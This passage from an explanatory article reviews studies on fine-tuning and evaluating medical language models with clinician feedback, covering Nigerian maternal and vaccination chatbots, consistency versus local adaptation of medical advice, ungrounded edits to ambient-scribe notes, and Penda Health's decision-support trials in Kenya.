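| Measure | Maternal health, original / fine-tuned | Vaccination, original / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.07 / 4.27 | 4.25 / 4.03 |
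| Medical errors flagged | 4 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Safety concerns flagged | 8 / 3 | 3 / 15 |
| Answers flagged as unsuitable for the context | 2 / 1 | 6 / 16 |
| Average preference score | 4.11 / 4.47 | 4.14 / 4.16 |

The physicians preferred the fine-tuned maternal health model in 78% of cases. This is promising, but both physicians are co-authors who work for HelpMum, and they may have recognised the style of its material. Flagged problems fell from 14 to 7, but that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

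The vaccination model clearly got worse. Most safety concerns about it involved keeping vaccines cold, and one physician noted that it underestimated time limits on prepared vaccines during power cuts. GPT-4o had generated about 89% of the vaccination training data from web pages, and clinicians had written none of it. Clinicians had curated about 32% of the maternal data. Ajibade and colleagues plausibly blame data quality, but the vaccination set was also a quarter the size of the maternal set and covered a different subject.

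The physicians flagged five times as many safety concerns in the fine-tuned vaccination model as in the other, but gave the two models almost the same overall preference scores. Training on those preferences alone would have given a developer little signal to steer the model away from dangerous advice. The problem showed up in the separate ratings for accuracy, safety, clarity and local context.

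Because the raters were local, they could also spot advice that was sound elsewhere but impractical locally. One of them criticised the original model for recommending ultrasound scans more often than rural clinics could provide them. That advice would probably have counted as correct under a translated American answer key.

### One standard or local ones

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) describes two positions on what a good answer is. The consistency position is that a question should get the same answer in every language, while the adaptation position is that the answer may change with the asker's culture and health system.

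Medical advice should be consistent across languages, partly for fairness. A drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and nobody should get worse advice for asking in Hindi. Differences between languages are often errors. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which two models underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese rather than English. A shared standard also makes better use of scarce experts, because one panel's judgement can serve many languages.

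Supporters of adaptation reply that the supposedly universal standard usually comes from one country. Guidelines differ even between rich countries with access to the same research. American guidelines use a tool with about ten variables to estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with more than 50.

Bui and colleagues also describe a test by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that advises Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost points on HealthBench's rubrics because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice omitted American federal law. If those rubrics were used as a training reward, they would train a model to give Indian mothers irrelevant legal information.

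Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose consistency, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German result differed significantly from an even split. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Language models asked to answer as medical professionals chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with an average of 53.7% for the medical professionals surveyed, so the models' answers can't replace those of clinicians.

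The survey asked whether the language of a question should affect the answer, which is different from asking whether the patient's location should. A German doctor could want the same answer in German and Turkish and still expect both versions to follow German guidelines. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that language does not reliably indicate culture, since a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires.

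Much of the dispute is easier to resolve when location is treated separately from language. A child's dose of paracetamol by weight should be the same in every language. A malaria test makes sense for a feverish child in Kano whether the parent writes in Hausa or English, but not for a child in London who has never travelled. The medicines a shop stocks and a pharmacist may sell also depend on the place. As with the baby's age, a correction that assumes a country is a grounded edit only if the prompt indicates that country, and writing in Hausa does not prove that a parent lives in Nigeria.

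Custom is harder to handle because it can conflict with evidence about what works. The traditional half of HiMed covers seven officially recognised Indian systems of medicine, and nearly half of its 286,657 training items concern homeopathy, which has not reliably outperformed placebo in trials. HiMed-8B scored 76.0% on the traditional test, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues say that such scores reflect agreement with curricula and exams, not clinical validity. A model can harm a child with a fever by recommending the remedy a homeopathy textbook prescribes, even if that answer is correct on the test.

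Ignoring traditional medicine isn't safe either. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care, and a model that has no information about herbs cannot warn that one may interact with a prescribed drug. In a sensible preference pair, the preferred answer would discuss the remedy respectfully and accurately but still send the child for a malaria test. Whether a treatment works would then be judged by the same standard everywhere, while local standards would apply to how people get care and talk about it.

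Neither group of researchers has tested which approach helps patients more. Dey and colleagues did not measure how the Indian women used the chatbot's advice, and the researchers who recommended asking health questions in English did not check whether the English answers were more useful to the people asking. A trial could give parents in Kano either a faithful translation of a standard answer or a version that Nigerian clinicians had adapted, then record how many understood when to seek care and could act on the advice.

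## Clinicians' edits in deployed systems

Many American clinics now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Doctors have to check the draft before signing it, so their corrections provide expert feedback without extra annotation work. The draft and the signed note look like a preference pair, with the signed note as the chosen answer.

However, doctors often know things that the model was not told, and they include them in their edits. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 anonymised encounters in which clinicians had edited an AI scribe's drafts. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's inputs do not support, like the age that the nurse added to the advice about the feverish baby.

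The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With so few checked, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, or higher if the language model missed some cases.

### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues first break each correction into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason. They then draw three distinctions:

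- clinical or non-clinical: whether the edit changes the medical content or only the layout and style
- grounded or ungrounded: whether the model's inputs support a clinical edit
- global or personal: whether most clinicians would make the edit or it reflects one clinician's habits

Clinicians make five types of edits: they correct errors, add missing information, cut inessential details, make terms more specific, and change how certain a statement sounds.

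Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they probably have pneumonia and prescribes amoxicillin. A scribe drafts the sentence "The patient has pneumonia and will start antibiotics." An X-ray report arrives an hour after the visit, and the doctor then corrects the draft. The correction contains four atomic edits: it marks the diagnosis as probable, names amoxicillin, adds the X-ray result, and turns the sentence into a short list.

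| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Global or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics" becomes "amoxicillin" | Yes, more specific | Yes, the doctor named the drug | Global |
| "Has pneumonia" becomes "probably has pneumonia" | Yes, less certain | Yes, the doctor said "probably" | Arguably either |
| The X-ray result appears | Yes, an addition | No, it arrived after the recording | Global |
| The sentence becomes a list | No | Not applicable | Personal |

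The X-ray result is true and may be the most useful line in the note, but the model could not have worked it out from the recording. Fine-tuning on the signed note can teach the model only that notes about pneumonia tend to mention an X-ray, so it may invent one in a later note.

DPO might be no safer, because it learns from the differences between the draft and the signed note, including the X-ray result. Corrected translations mostly avoid this problem because the translator and the program work from the same sentence.

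### A public stand-in for private records

No public dataset of real clinicians' edits to such drafts existed, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic one, MIMIC-III-Ext-BHC-Edit. It draws on 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised patient records. The task is to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

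Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) drafted this section from each patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits. It changed first the medical content of each draft and then the style to match the summary that the patient's own clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

GPT-5.5 also acted as the tagger. It compared each draft with its edited version, listed and classified the atomic edits, and checked the clinical ones against the patient's earlier notes. The researchers filtered out unwanted edits by reversing them, which meant removing an insertion, restoring a deletion or putting back the original wording. One filter reversed only ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also reversed personal edits. In the pneumonia example, the first filter would remove the X-ray result and keep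 the list, while the stricter one would also turn the list back into a sentence.

The tagger agreed with experts on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of cases, and on whether it was grounded in 75% to 80%. It agreed with them on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%), about what chance would give, since the sample contained nearly equal numbers of each. The experts were unanimous on only 64% of these edits. Results from the stricter filter should be read with this low agreement in mind.

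### Training on raw and filtered edits

The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts, with and without filtering. The table shows two of their measures. Overlap, from 0 to 1, compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's. The accuracy rating, from 1 to 5, reflects how faithful the summary is to the earlier notes.

| Training | Gemma, overlap | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, overlap | Qwen, accuracy |
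|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 0.355 | 3.16 | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made Qwen's summaries overlap much more with a doctor's but cut their accuracy by almost a point and a half. Llama's accuracy fell by about a point, from 2.92 to 1.95. Filtering the edits kept nearly all of the gain in overlap for Gemma and Qwen, recovered most of the accuracy Qwen had lost, and left Gemma more accurate than before training.

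A developer who tracked only overlap would have chosen the raw edits, even though the researchers had removed unsupported claims from the reference summaries used in that test. Overlap rises when a model includes what the doctor included, but it may not fall when the model invents something else.

Training on the clinicians' own summaries instead of edited drafts also made all three models less faithful to the notes. The problem can therefore arise whenever the person writing the example knows more than the model, not only when clinicians edit drafts.

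Another test on Qwen shows that a filter that misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits could leave much of the damage in place. Qwen's accuracy rating was 1.94 with none of the edits tagged as ungrounded reversed, 2.40 with half reversed, 2.72 with three-quarters and 3.32 with all of them, while overlap barely changed. Reversing the last quarter accounted for over 40% of the recovery. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the tagger, accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

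Nurse practitioners also compared the summaries for ten admissions, without knowing which model wrote each one. They judged whether each trained model's summary was better supported by the patient's notes than the untrained model's.

| Training | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reversed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

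Ten admissions is a very small sample, but the difference, eight worse summaries against one, is consistent with the automated scores. The untrained models averaged only 2.3 to 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy, so matching them is a modest achievement. The nurse practitioners did not judge which summaries were more useful.

The study covers one type of document, and some details may look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks the note that recorded them. Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, a company that sells an ambient scribe and would benefit from a way to train on edits. Their warning about raw edits runs against the company's interest, so in that respect it is easier to trust than their success with the filter.

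### How doctors edit real drafts

Jeong and colleagues could attribute the loss of accuracy to ungrounded edits because they controlled which edits each model learned from. Hospital records cannot support that conclusion because they don't show how a model trained on doctors' edits would behave. They do show how much doctors edit, what they leave unchanged and what they are trying to achieve, all of which researchers have to assume in a simulation.

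Real edits appear much lighter than the simulated ones. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, changed a median of 9% of the words. In the experiment, GPT-5.5's edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, so at least about two-thirds of the edited text was new. The tasks differ, and a commercial scribe probably writes better drafts than a small open model. Still, raw edits might do less harm in practice than in the experiment because there are fewer of them.

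How much clinicians edit a draft is a poor guide to its quality. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% depending on the physician. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34%, even though they reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they rated.

Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched, but a developer who trains on these with KTO as approved answers may be including faulty notes. When physicians checked 356 drafts for faults, they found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Taylor and colleagues did not match these ratings to the edits, so it is unclear whether the untouched drafts were good or the physicians barely read them.

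Unused drafts are just as ambiguous. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that in real pilots, clinicians used few AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they used. At a New York health system described in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff used 19.4% of drafts. But the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Many drafts therefore went unused without being rejected.

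The New York study also found that physicians preferred shorter drafts while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, which may be why edits from different people are hard to pool. *Evaluating LLM Alignment for Patient Message Response Drafting* (Seegmiller et al., 2026) therefore measures how well a model's drafts fit individual clinicians and how much editing the drafts would need.

### Why doctors make their changes

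Most edits to clinical notes concern medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%. In one note, a doctor changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the categories (a kappa of 0.57), which suggests that the tagger has difficulty partly because the task itself is hard.

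Other edits replace everyday words with technical ones, such as "pain" with "myalgia", the term for muscle pain. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this pattern, which Jeong and colleagues count as making a term more specific. Technical terms suit a note that other doctors will read, but a chatbot trained to make the same substitutions would be harder for a worried parent to understand.

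The text of an edit often does not reveal why the clinician made it. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons for their edits, and 17 mentioned protecting the record from errors. A neurosurgeon had to document weeks of physical therapy before an insurer would approve an operation. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection. Such edits are expert feedback, but some of the expertise concerns American insurers and courts and would be of little use to a clinic in Kano.

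The interviews also suggest that giving the scribe more information would be a better remedy for ungrounded edits than deleting them. Clinicians wanted it to read the patient's existing record, and some had started to describe aloud what they saw, such as which arm had a rash. An edit that was ungrounded before these changes could be grounded after them, so a developer would need to store exactly what the model had received when it wrote each draft.

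Doctors' edits can make a draft either less or more certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked at how edits to 62,811 sections of notes changed the certainty of the text. Replacements made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. These counts are noisy because they depend on a word list that includes "or" and "if", but they give little support to a rule that a scribe should always hedge more.

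Some edits are grounded but still undesirable. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same hospital, found potentially stigmatising words in 21.4% of drafted sections and 24.0% of finished ones. These totals don't mean much because the word list is too broad, including words such as "control" and "states". Some of the counts for individual words are more informative. For example, doctors introduced "refused" in 109 places and removed it in 12. If the patient did turn down a treatment, a filter for grounding would keep the word, and the model would learn to use it.

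### Feedback from clinics in Kenya

The studies of edits to notes all come from the United States. One Kenyan project has produced a good deal of the evidence on clinical decision support based on large language models in poorly resourced clinics, which *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes as scarce. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinicians' reactions changed the tool.

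In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice. They did so in about 60% of visits, and reviewers found many cases where clinicians did not act on correct and useful advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically, with a green, yellow or red signal. An early design checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable reversing it, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record.

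Penda also relaxed the red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinicians worked too much. A thumbs-down on such an alert would have recorded only that the clinician disliked it, not whether the advice was wrong, late or impractical. Penda used what it learned to change the prompt and the software instead of training the model. This needed far fewer examples and made it easy to switch to a new model.

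Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reductions were 19% and 22%. Some of the researchers worked at Penda or at OpenAI, which made the model. The clinicians also changed during the study, and the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Feedback collected late in a deployment may therefore describe different notes from feedback collected early, and an experiment on a fixed dataset cannot reproduce that shift.

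*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics that makes ignored warnings easier to interpret. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

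Only 82 of the 1,000 alerts were not rated safe, so at least 150 of the 232 alerts that clinicians ignored were rated safe. A developer who treated ignored advice as the rejected half of a preference pair would therefore teach the model to withhold many sound warnings. The experts' judgments would make better labels, though they could also be wrong if a clinician had a reason missing from the record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

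The trial also tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Clinicians with the tool wrote more complete notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher), so the trial could not establish a benefit. A model trained on clinicians' edits would learn to write notes that clinicians accept. Because better notes did not clearly improve health in the Kenyan trial, patients' health is worth measuring separately.
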